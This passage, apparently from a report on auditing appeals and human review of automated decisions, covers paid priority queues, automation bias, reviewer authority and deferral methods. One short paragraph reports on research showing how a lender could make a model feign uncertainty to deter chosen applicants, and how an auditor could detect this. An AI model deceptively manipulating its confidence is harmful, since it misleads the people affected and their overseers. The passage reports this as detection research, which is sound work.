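A priority route can give someone faster review, more attention or a different result, and the auditor should test for each separately. Speed is the easiest to test because the organisation's records should show how long each person waited for a human to open the case. The auditor also needs to know whether a disputed post stayed up during the wait, since a delay helps the user if it did and hurts them if it was taken down.

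To compare how much attention cases receive, the auditor can look at the minutes spent on each case, the reviewers' seniority, and whether they may apply exceptions. More attention can change results even when everyone applies the same rules. Under cross-check, if the regional team found that a listed user's post broke no rule, the matter generally ended there, but a finding against the user went to a second team for confirmation. If each team were independently wrong 10% of the time, the two together would remove 1% of harmless posts, compared with 10% for a single team, but they would leave up 19% of posts that broke the rules.

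Testing whether these routes lead to different results takes more care, because people who pay may have better or worse cases than people who don't. An organisation could give free priority to a random selection of people in the ordinary queue and compare their results with those of the people who remain in it. If it won't run that experiment, outside reviewers can re-decide a sample of cases from both routes without knowing which route each case took. They should count both the wrong decisions that the organisation left in place and the correct ones it reversed, since privileged users may be getting either more accurate decisions or undeserved leniency.

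American immigration law openly allows people to pay for a faster response. For a fee of nearly $3,000, the immigration service promises to act on most petitions for foreign workers within 15 business days or refund the fee. A quick answer can determine whether someone starts a job on time, but the fee doesn't change the legal standard, and the promised action may be a refusal or a request for more evidence. This "premium processing" applies to first decisions, not to appeals.

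Premium processing can slow down the ordinary service. In 2017 the agency suspended premium processing for H-1B visas, which cover skilled workers, for several months, saying that a surge in premium requests had kept it from dealing with older petitions. When Congress expanded premium processing in 2020, it told the agency to make sure other applicants did not wait longer as a result.

### What priority does to the queue

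A simple model shows how much longer other people wait when some cases get priority. Suppose that, on average, a review team receives nine cases a day and can decide 10. The standard single-server model treats the team as one reviewer. It assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently (a Poisson process) and that the time needed to decide each one follows an exponential distribution. Priority cases and other cases take equally long on average, nobody gives up, and the reviewer finishes the current case before starting a priority one. Within each group, the oldest case goes first.

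Let λ be the number of cases arriving each day, μ the number the team can decide, and p the share of people who pay. The average wait before review begins, in working days, is:

- one queue: λ ÷ [μ(μ − λ)]
- people who pay: λ ÷ [μ(μ − pλ)]
- people who don't: λ ÷ [(μ − pλ)(μ − λ)]

| | People who pay | People who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases a day, no priority | – | 0.90 |
| 10 cases a day, a fifth pay | 0.11 | 1.10 |
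| 10 cases a day, four-fifths pay | 0.32 | 3.21 |
| 11 cases a day, a fifth pay | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 11 cases a day, no priority | – | 0.41 |

If a fifth of people pay and the team's capacity stays the same, payers save most of a day and everyone else waits about a fifth of a day longer. The average wait is still 0.9 days, because priority only changes the order of the cases. As more people pay, people who can't afford to pay wait even longer. If everyone paid, they would all be back to an average wait of 0.9 days, and only the organisation would benefit.

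If the fees raise capacity to 11 cases a day, people who don't pay wait 0.49 days, little more than half as long as before. An increase to about 10.2 would be enough to keep their wait from growing. A little extra capacity shortens the queue a lot because the team is so busy, with nine cases arriving each day and capacity for 10.

Giving paying customers longer reviews delays everyone else far more than giving them faster ones. If a fifth of people pay and each of their cases takes 50% longer, the team is busy 99% of the time and everyone else waits more than 15 days on average. If their cases take twice as long, 1.08 days of work arrive every day and the backlog grows without limit. An organisation that promises paying customers a more thorough review therefore has to hire more reviewers or take the extra time from everyone else.

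### Should organisations sell priority?

Supporters of paid priority point out that delay harms some people more than others. A trader whose shop page is suspended loses money every day, while the owner of a dormant account may not notice. A fee lets people show how urgent their case is without staff having to investigate. But what people will pay also depends on how much money they have, and the decision they are contesting may have taken away the income they would have used to pay. The organisation could instead ask people whether they earn a living from the account, although some would exaggerate.

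Supporters also argue that fees pay for reviewers and so help people who don't pay. This holds in the model if the money goes to reviewers, which an auditor can check in the accounts. Supporters add that paying is voluntary, so anyone who pays must expect to benefit. That is true of the payers, but other people wait longer because of them and did not agree to it.

Opponents of paid review argue that an organisation that has wrongly suspended someone owes that person a prompt correction and should not charge for it. One reply is that many appeals are unfounded, and the organisation can't tell which ones until it has reviewed them. Refunding the fee to people who win, as happens at Europe's dispute bodies, would answer only part of the opponents' objection.

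They also worry that a paid route makes it profitable to neglect the free one. In the model, if the organisation cuts capacity from 10 cases a day to 9.5, the wait rises from 1.10 days to 2.34 for people who don't pay, but only from 0.11 to 0.12 for those who do. The cut saves money and gives more people a reason to pay. Competition may restrain a company whose customers can leave, but not a benefits agency. A published limit on the free wait would be a stronger check, especially if the organisation had to stop selling priority whenever it exceeded the limit.

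Another objection is that privileged users stop pressing for improvements to the ordinary system, a worry also raised by the credit bureaus' reported V.I.P. lists. Tech Policy Press published a version of this argument about cross-check, that manual exceptions let Meta use software to enforce its rules strictly while avoiding the removals that would hurt the company most. The columnist's case is some evidence against the objection, since she wrote about Gmail's appeals even after she had her account back and called her own rescue unfair. But she had been through the ordinary process first, whereas Meta did not tell people they were on the cross-check lists.

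Charging for faster review is defensible if the fees fund enough reviewers to keep the wait from growing for people who don't pay, and if the same reviewers apply the same rules to everyone. Charging for a better chance of having a mistake corrected is much harder to defend, because the people left with a worse chance didn't cause the mistakes in their cases.

### Are prominent accounts different?

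Meta defends cross-check mainly by pointing to audience size, an argument that doesn't depend on anyone paying. Mistakenly removing content from a page with a million followers deprives far more people of something they wanted to see than the same mistake on a page with 50. Reviewers are scarce, so they can prevent more harm by checking the large page first.

But a large audience also makes it more harmful to leave a bad post up. Lévesque writes that when the footballer Neymar posted sexual images of someone without their consent, people viewed them more than 56 million times before Facebook took them down. A large audience is therefore a reason to review prominent accounts quickly and accurately, but not to leave every flagged post up in the meantime. The Board recommended removing or hiding the most serious posts while reviewers decide, and Meta replied that it already removed some extremely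 severe content at that stage.

The defence also rests only on the loss to followers. A hairdresser who takes bookings through Instagram may have few followers, but she can lose her living if the platform suspends her account by mistake. The defence doesn't justify protecting advertisers for the sake of revenue either, unless their ads matter to a great many people.

Lists make the most sense for people whom others try to silence with false reports, such as journalists and dissidents. Their posts attract more mistaken flags, so they need more review to get the same protection as everyone else. But the Board found that Meta had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, and a less clear path for journalists and civil society groups.

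Meta could use data it already has to test its defence that potential harm explains who is on the lists. Its ranking program estimates how likely each flag is to be mistaken and how many people the post will reach. If the defence is right, flagged posts from listed accounts should score much higher on those two measures than other flagged posts. Meta would need some other justification for listing accounts whose posts score no higher.

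## Testing whether the human review is real

People who reach a reviewer gain little if the reviewer just confirms what the software decided. In the worked example, 288 of group A's 1,000 errors reach a human, compared with 70 of group B's. If B had A's access but its reviewers caught only one in 20 of the errors they saw, they would correct 14. If B kept its present access but had reviewers as good as A's, they would correct 53.

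In September, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach a view that the software has not simply shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need the practical power to act on that view in the time available. The government's response was due on 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners sent the prime minister Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

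An auditor can check six things, in this order: what the reviewer sees, how much time the reviewer has, whether the reviewer may overrule the software, what consequences the reviewer faces for overruling it, how often the reviewer does so, and whether the reviewer is right. The checks work equally well for staff who approve decisions before they go out.

### What the reviewer sees

The auditor should open a sample of decided appeals on the screen the reviewer used. If the screen shows only the software's result and the data behind it, the reviewer can do little more than repeat the calculation. It should also show the appellant's own explanation and any documents they sent. Lenders handling American credit disputes often did not see this material.

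Even a reviewer with the whole file may defer to the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

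*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Some of those workers may not have bothered to check. But the radiologists were doing a familiar task, so lack of effort or expertise can't be the whole explanation.

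*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* reports the experiment most relevant to appeals. Education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, randomly labelled as a human's or an AI's. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark under the AI label. When it was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference. An adverse decision resembles a harsh score, so this bias would work against people who appeal. Not telling reviewers whether a person or a program made the original decision might reduce the bias.

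It is less clear whether reviewers should form their own view before they see the software's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. A trial published in November 2026 provides contrary evidence. In the trial, described in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% remarked unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

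One group in that trial had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. It did no better overall, and in the final block it did worse, scoring 52% compared with 65%. With so few physicians, the difference may be chance, and an AI rarely fails this abruptly. The physicians scored 58% when the AI was always wrong, so they rejected its answers more often than they followed them. An organisation could test what works for its own staff by hiding the software's answer in a random half of reviews and having outside reviewers check the results.

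### How long the reviewer has

Cigna, a large American health insurer, is the best-known example of a review that takes almost no time. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that its doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx flagged claims where the diagnosis was not on Cigna's list of those it would cover for that test or treatment. Doctors then signed off on denying the flagged claims in batches, without opening the patients' files.

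Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, used no AI, and helped the company pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It also said the checks took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

Patients could still get the bill. The company's description also leaves the doctors' role unclear, because their signatures added nothing if the codes settled the matter, and 1.2 seconds was too short to decide it if the codes did not. Cigna couldn't count on appeals to catch the mistakes either, since one of its own documents estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

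Some cases take only seconds to review properly, such as a duplicate bill, so the auditor needs to know how long a careful review of each type of case takes. The careful reviewers who re-decide the random sample can record their times for this purpose. If they need 20 minutes for a disability claim and the appeals staff typically close one in three minutes, the staff are probably skipping something. The auditor should check the shortest reviews as well as the average, and look for multiple cases that one person closed in the same second. Long times are less informative, because a reviewer can leave a file open over lunch.

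### Whether the reviewer may overrule the software, and at what cost

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says organisations wrongly assume, among other things, that human overseers have authority. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

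*Beyond Automation* explains that Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act, once they apply, will require that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse an output, and that they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To find out whether staff have that authority in practice, and not just in their job descriptions, the auditor can ask for recent cases in which a reviewer reversed a decision alone, and for any in which a supervisor then restored the original decision.

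Reviewers with the authority to override a decision may still be afraid to use it. The EDPS notes that some hold back because the software may prove right. Performance targets can have the same effect, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the software should not harm a reviewer's career. If managers expect eight cases an hour, and confirming a refusal takes one click while reversing it takes a page of reasons and a supervisor's signature, a conscientious reviewer will miss the target. UnitedHealth's reported target for the length of rehabilitation stays would discourage overrides even more directly, if staff had to meet it.

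An auditor can measure how long reviewers take to confirm and to reverse decisions, read the reviewers' targets, and compare the appraisals of reviewers who reverse many decisions with those of reviewers who reverse few. Requiring equally full reasons for confirming and reversing would remove one of the penalties for reversing, though it would also make every review slower.

### How often reviewers overrule it, and whether they are right

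If reviewers almost never reverse a decision, either the software is nearly always right or the reviewers are not really reviewing. But a high reversal rate doesn't prove they are reviewing well. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

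On an appeals desk, the right answer comes from re-deciding a sample of the appeals. In the worked example, human reviewers saw 2,880 appeals from group A, and they never reversed a correct decision. Suppose instead that they reversed 10% of the correct ones:

| Original decision | Reviewer upheld it | Reviewer reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 72 | 216 |
| Correct | 2,333 | 259 |

The organisation ends up with more wrong decisions than if it had heard no appeals, although the reversal rate rises from 7.5% to 16.5% and the review might look more active. Reviewers correct 216 errors but introduce 259. Nine in ten of these appeals challenge a correct decision, so the new errors outnumber the corrections once reviewers wrongly reverse more than about 8% of those correct decisions.

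A simple count gives both kinds of error equal weight, but they often aren't equally serious. Paying a month's benefit to someone who isn't entitled to it may do much less harm than leaving an entitled family without food. An organisation should decide openly how many mistaken reversals it would accept for each wrong refusal it corrects.

The auditor can test individual reviewers by slipping invented cases with known answers into their queues. With a hundred cases that contain an error, the auditor could measure a 75% catch rate to within about eight or nine points. Measuring mistaken reversals takes a similar number of cases that were decided correctly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that known errors are also useful in training. Even a plain warning may help, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warned people took on less of an AI's bias.

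### Overrides that widen or narrow gaps

Reviewers may use their discretion unequally. Since 2011, Kentucky law has made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges can override it. The economist Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the lenient default more often, which widened the gap across the state. In another study of Kentucky, Megan Stevenson found that judges adjusted to the tool's recommendations but then drifted back toward their earlier practices.

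The scores can be biased, so removing the judges' discretion would not necessarily have been fairer. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child mistreatment see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that if decisions had followed the score alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to nine points. In interviews, staff said they weighed the whole case and made up for what the software could not take into account.

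The comparison is partly hypothetical, because the county did not design the tool to decide alone. A smaller gap in investigations also does not show that staff investigated the right families. But the two studies do show that human discretion does not always favour or always harm a disadvantaged group. The effect depends on what the reviewers know and which way they tend to depart from the software.

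A laboratory experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen suggests that the score and the human can also make each other worse. Participants judged pretrial cases with or without a risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the score did not make them more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

An auditor should therefore take cases with the same score and compare how often reviewers made the result harsher or more lenient for each group. The random sample can then show whether the differences came from reviewers correcting errors or introducing them. The overall reversal rate could stay the same even if reviewers became more lenient with one group and stricter with another.

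### Oversight as an excuse

Green later argued that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms and found that they often rely on people to do work that the evidence suggests people can't do reliably, as Crick explains. Such a policy can legitimise a bad system, because officials can answer criticism of the software by saying that a human makes the final decision, and can blame that human when something goes wrong.

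Some evidence suggests that people think better of a system with a human in it. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes, then showed 223 participants a scenario in which a city looked for illegal rentals. Participants rated the decision-maker as more able and more benevolent when a human worked with the software than when the software acted alone. Those who rated it as more able also tended to see the process as fairer. Participants had no record of the human catching a mistake, so the human's presence was enough to improve the ratings. But earlier experiments comparing the two arrangements had mixed results, and a scenario about somebody else's rental is weak evidence of how people react when they lose their own income.

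Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its human overseers can do what it expects of them, and the public would have a chance to reject the plan. HMRC might have failed such a test with the temporary staff who approved its Child Benefit suspensions. Green's argument mainly concerns human overseers whose presence justifies using the software. It does not show that someone who has already received a wrong decision would be better off without anyone to appeal to.

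### A right to a better machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that the law should not give people a general right to human review of automated decisions. He limits this claim to decisions that governments make in large numbers, with enough past data for good predictions, and he excludes moral judgements and questions of cause and effect.

He argues first that software often makes fewer mistakes than people in predictions of this kind, so adding a person may make the results worse. He also questions the usual argument that human decisions better respect dignity. A claimant may find an official's reasoning as hard to understand as a program's, and may feel more humiliated by a hurried stranger who asks about her life than by a form.

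A shorter essay, Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, adds that appeals can worsen inequality. Suppose an algorithm wrongly favours pupils at wealthy schools. Wealthier families are also more likely to appeal, and some will persuade a reviewer to raise a grade that was correct. Nobody appeals against a grade that is too high. Appeals would then widen the original gap and could increase the number of errors.

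Huq therefore proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the software would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the normal standards of its industry, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Regulators would enforce the right through compulsory audits, so nobody would need to bring a case.

Some of these premises have better support than others. Huq notes that Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when a human worked with the computer, though still nearly half the time. But the humans worked on different cases from those the computer decided alone, so this doesn't show how much they improved the decisions. Property tax appeals in Cook County support the claim that appeals can widen a gap, but credit disputes suggest that they don't always do so. Huq wrote that there was no strong evidence of automation bias in machine learning. Experiments since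 then have provided some, which mostly supports his argument, because a reviewer who defers to the software adds little.

The argument is weakest for facts that only one person can supply. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq replies that a case like hers shows the immediate benefit of human review, but that over time a right to it might not be the best way to reduce errors. That may be true of the system as a whole, but without human review Taylor would have gone without housing assistance while the system improved.

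### A right to contest

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, also American legal scholars, argued in 2021 that people should be able to contest significant AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They regard this ability as a core principle of the rule of law. American proposals had mostly relied on audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban pointed out that the GDPR imposes similar duties and also gives individuals rights, so a legislature can do both.

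They compared existing schemes to see how a usable right might work, including the Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers mistaken charges on American credit cards. A cardholder who writes to the card company within 60 days can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation, and the company has to resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. This means the cardholder doesn't need savings to wait for the result, as a parent did when HMRC had suspended their Child Benefit.

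The two positions lead to different tests of equality. Huq's approach mainly compares groups' error rates before any appeal, and its great advantage is that an audit can help people who never complain. Under Kaminski and Urban's approach, equal access also requires that people in each group can actually use the right, which depends on notices, deadlines, help and a reviewer who passes the six checks.

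In the worked example, 784 of group A's errors and 958 of group B's remain after appeals. Halving the software's error rate without changing the appeals process would reduce these to 392 and 479, which would help both groups and halve the gap between them. Abolishing appeals at that point would close the gap but leave each group with 500 errors, so even group B, which gains little from appeals, would be worse off. Group B would be better off without appeals only if reviewers reversed too many correct decisions, and that possibility is the strongest reason to test reviewers before giving more people access to them.

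## Deciding which cases a limited number of reviewers see

Reviewers can look at only some of the cases, so an organisation needs a rule for choosing which. Most organisations review the cases of people who ask. An organisation can instead refer cases automatically, choosing those where the software's confidence is lowest, those where people stand to lose most, or a random sample.

| Rule | Whom it favours | How it fails | Where the failure shows |
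|---|---|---|---|
| On request | People who know their rights and have time or help | Misses wrong decisions that nobody appeals | Errors in a random sample of unappealed decisions |
| Software's uncertainty | People whose cases the software finds hard | Misses confident mistakes | Errors among the software's most confident decisions |
| Stakes | People with large losses, as the organisation measures them | Misses small losses, however many there are | Error rates by size of loss, and losses compared with income |
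| At random | Nobody | Spends most reviews on correct decisions | Share of reviews that find an error |

### A thousand reviews

Suppose the organisation in the two-group example, which made 1,000 wrong decisions in each group, can carry out 1,000 reviews. Suppose also that people now seldom appeal correct decisions, so 1,000 reviews are enough for every appeal that gets through. If the organisation reviews cases on request, the reviewers see 358 wrong decisions, 288 in group A and 70 in group B. If it instead draws 1,000 cases at random from all 20,000, they see about 100 wrong decisions, about half in each group.

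Random selection treats the groups equally but reaches fewer errors in both. Even group B has more of its errors reviewed on request (70) than at random (50). But this advantage depends on people knowing whether they have a good case. In the earlier version of the example, people appealed correct decisions about as readily as wrong ones, and it took 3,440 reviews to reach the same 358 errors. A thousand of those reviews would have reached about 104 errors, 84 in group A and 20 in group B. An auditor can tell which situation applies by comparing the error rate among reviewed appeals with the error rate in a random sample of decisions.

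### Referring the cases the software is unsure about

Selective classification uses a model's own confidence to decide which of its answers should stand. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied a common version for yes-or-no questions:

1. The model gives its preferred answer and estimates the probability p that this answer is right.
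2. A formula converts p into a confidence score, c = ½ ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The score is zero when p is 50% and rises as p approaches 100%.
3. If c is at least as high as a chosen threshold τ, the answer stands. Otherwise the model abstains, and a human can decide.

Two measures describe the result:

- coverage = P(c ≥ τ)
- selective accuracy = P(the answer is right, given that c ≥ τ)

With a threshold of 1, the model abstains whenever p is below about 88%. With 1,000 reviews for 20,000 decisions, the organisation would choose the threshold that gives 95% coverage.

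Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average. Jones and colleagues tested whether every group benefits, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In one, the model classified how pairs of sentences were related. When it abstained on half the pairs, its accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In another, where the model classified hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

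When a model abstains on cases where its confidence is low, its accuracy on the rest can fall, because it may be more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. Suppose it gets 60 of a group's 100 cases right, but has high confidence in only 20 of those and in 30 of its 40 mistakes. If it decides only the 50 high-confidence cases, its accuracy drops from 60% to 40%. This can happen when a model learns a misleading shortcut. For example, a model trained to detect fluid around the lung may learn to detect the chest tubes doctors use to treat it, and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube. Those patients may not have been treated yet, and a confidence threshold might not send them to a doctor.

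Jones and colleagues found that abstaining improved accuracy for every group if they first trained the models to be about equally accurate for each group. But this training requires knowing which group each person in the data belongs to, and organisations often don't have that information.

The method can also work less well in some languages. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested openly available language models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the models were more confident in the right one 82% of the time in English but only 60% in the African languages, compared with 50% by chance. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. The models were also less accurate on those questions, so poor confidence estimates don't explain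 the whole gap. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Still, an organisation that used such a model would have to send nearly all of these speakers' cases to reviewers or accept more mistakes in them.

Uncertainty is sometimes similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how pupils will answer questions. The models abstained at similar rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender (19–22% of predictions). The rate was higher for older pupils, probably because their mathematics was harder.

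Being sent to a human can also be a disadvantage. A referral gives someone already refused another chance, but it may only add delay for someone still waiting for a first answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that hides a model's prediction from staff when the model is too uncertain. Applicants from groups with thin credit histories would more often get a slower decision that depends on the individual loan officer. The paper argues that this could be unlawful indirect discrimination in Britain unless the lender can justify it, and that showing staff the prediction with a warning would be easier to defend legally. It is not known whether showing the prediction with a warning would lead to better decisions.

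A dishonest organisation could exploit that delay. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows how a lender could make its model falsely uncertain about chosen applicants, then discourage them with a burdensome review instead of refusing them. It also describes how an outside auditor could detect the manipulation.

Finally, a confidence score reflects only what is in the data. Nothing in HMRC's travel data would have led software to give a low score to the conclusion that Cerys was still abroad, and Robodebt's averaging formula did not measure uncertainty. Referring uncertain decisions to reviewers would have helped few of the people in either case.

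### Learning when a human would do better

A confidence threshold also ignores how good the reviewer is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method called learning to defer, which trains a model on past cases with both the correct answer and the human's decision. For each case, the model learns what to answer and whether to hand the case over. If s is 1 when it hands a case over and 0 when it doesn't, training minimises

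total cost = Σ [(1 − s) × cost of the model's error + s × (cost of the human's error + γ)]

where Σ means adding up all the cases, and γ is a charge for using the reviewer's time. An older method, rejection learning, leaves out the human's error and charges only γ. The two are equivalent if the human does equally well on every case.

Suppose a model is wrong about 30% of self-employed claimants and 10% of employees, while reviewers are wrong about 35% of the self-employed and 2% of employees. A confidence threshold would mostly refer the self-employed, whom reviewers judge less accurately than the model does. A model trained to defer would refer the employees, because reviewers judge them more accurately.

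To make the combined decisions fairer, Madras and colleagues added a penalty to the total cost:

penalty = α × ½ (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates)

The gaps are between two groups, and a larger α gives fairness more weight against accuracy. The experiments used real data on reoffending and health but simulated the human decision-makers. When the simulated human was strongly biased, the model referred the two groups' cases at different rates to counteract the bias. In another test, the researchers reversed 30% of the simulated human's answers about one subgroup, such as younger defendants. The model then referred fewer of that subgroup's cases, and the best combinations of human and model were more accurate than either the human or an ordinary model alone.

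In the two-group example, reviewers are better at correcting errors in group A's cases than in group B's. A model trained only to reduce errors would therefore tend to send them more of group A's appeals, even though group B already gets far fewer reviews. An organisation that notices this pattern should find out why its reviewers do worse with group B's cases before it lets the model steer those cases away from them. The reviewers may not read group B's language well, for example.

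Work from 2026 only partly addresses the fairness problem. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that the method of Madras and colleagues requires each person's group membership at decision time, and studies deferral without this requirement. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its method has no explicit fairness constraint.

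The choice of cases can also affect how well reviewers judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that three methods for deferring cases to people referred too many of the types that were rare in the training data. When set to refer 10% of chest X-rays, the methods referred 38–48% of those showing a collapsed lung. The researchers then had 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when these made up half the pictures, but 62% when they made up nine-tenths.

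Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that people expect a mixture of answers and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same one. If appeals reviewers react similarly, they could reverse some of the correct refusals in a queue where nine in ten are correct. Telling reviewers what mixture to expect may help, though amateurs sorting galaxies are only a rough guide to how trained staff behave.

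Reviewers' workload matters as well. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out when a system should refer a case if doing so delays others. It should do so if

cost of a wrong answer × (1 − h) > cost of one more case in the queue

where h is the share of answers at that confidence level that are right. The right-hand side depends on the backlog, so the same case might reach a human on a quiet Monday but not on a busy Friday. This may be efficient, but it would be hard to explain to the person refused on Friday.

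Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system learns whether an answer was right only if a human reviews it. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of case, it stops referring those cases, so the error is never corrected. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far. An organisation can get similar protection by randomly choosing a few decisions the system is confident about and having people review them.

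### Putting the largest losses first

An organisation can also require a human to review a case before anyone loses their home, medical treatment or livelihood. This protects people who would never have appealed. Medicare Advantage's automatic referral, by contrast, starts only after a first appeal.

Stakes alone are a poor guide, because a large decision may be almost certainly right. A better measure of what a review is worth is

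expected benefit = P(decision is wrong) × P(reviewer corrects it) × loss to the person

If reviewers are equally good at both kinds of case, a £6,000 refusal with a 1% chance of being wrong has the same priority as a £600 refusal with a 10% chance.

Measuring the loss in pounds would favour wealthier people, as it does in property tax appeals. Measuring it as a share of income would be fairer, though the organisation may not know people's incomes. Even then, an error that costs 10,000 people £20 each might never reach a reviewer. Reviewing a random sample of small losses would reveal such an error.

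### Mixing the rules and correcting everyone affected

Suppose one faulty rule caused 800 of the 2,000 wrong decisions in the example. A random sample of 1,000 of the 20,000 decisions would include about 40 of them. Correcting only those cases would help 40 people, while repealing the rule and reopening every decision based on it would correct all 800. From the 40 cases in the sample, the organisation could also estimate that the rule caused about 800 wrong decisions in total, give or take 240.

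Appeals could expose the same rule. If its errors were spread evenly, about 143 of the 358 wrong decisions that reached reviewers on request would involve it. But staff who settle each appeal separately may never notice the pattern, and reviewers may see few of the rule's errors if it mostly affects people who don't appeal. An organisation can also see the pattern and ignore it, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

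A small random sample helps guard against missing a faulty rule, and it takes few reviews away from appeals. Moving 100 of the 1,000 reviews from appeals to random checks would miss about 36 errors that people had appealed but find about 10 others. Those 100 checks would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least two cases of the faulty rule. The change would disadvantage the people whose appeals had to wait, so the organisation should delay their reviews rather than cancel them.

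Extending the correction to everyone also narrows the gap between the groups. If the 800 errors were split evenly between them, the correction rate would rise from 21.6% to about 53% in group A and from 4.2% to about 43% in group B. Group A's rate would then be about 1.2 times group B's, down from about five times, without anyone in group B having to learn about a right or fill in a form.

To find everyone affected by the same error, an organisation has to record which rule and data produced each decision. It also needs the legal power to reopen old cases, which Georgia's unemployment agency apparently lacked in many cases. It should then decide the cases again itself, because inviting people to apply would bring back the steps at which most of them drop out. Some people will turn out to be ineligible for another reason.

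Organisations have a financial reason to treat each successful appeal as a one-off, since refunding 800 people costs more than refunding 40. A regulator could require reviewers to record the cause of every reversal, and the organisation to look for similar cases whenever the cause was not specific to the person who appealed.

But repealing a rule can't correct errors like the one in Cerys's case, where only the family knew that they had come home, so people still need to be able to ask for a review. A sensible system would make this a right for everyone, refer the most serious losses automatically, and set aside a fixed share of reviews for random checks. The software's uncertainty could help order the queue, but it should never be a reason to deny someone a review.

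### What AI-written appeals change

This balance was worked out when writing an appeal took effort. Chatbots now explain rules and draft letters, which reduces all three burdens that Herd and Moynihan described.

Some evidence suggests that AI tools help people who might otherwise have stayed silent. The European Ombudsman received 3,490 complaints about EU institutions in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 in 2024. The office believes that part of the rise came from AI tools suggesting it to people who were looking for help. If so, the tools helped people learn that they could complain there. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) adds that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words.

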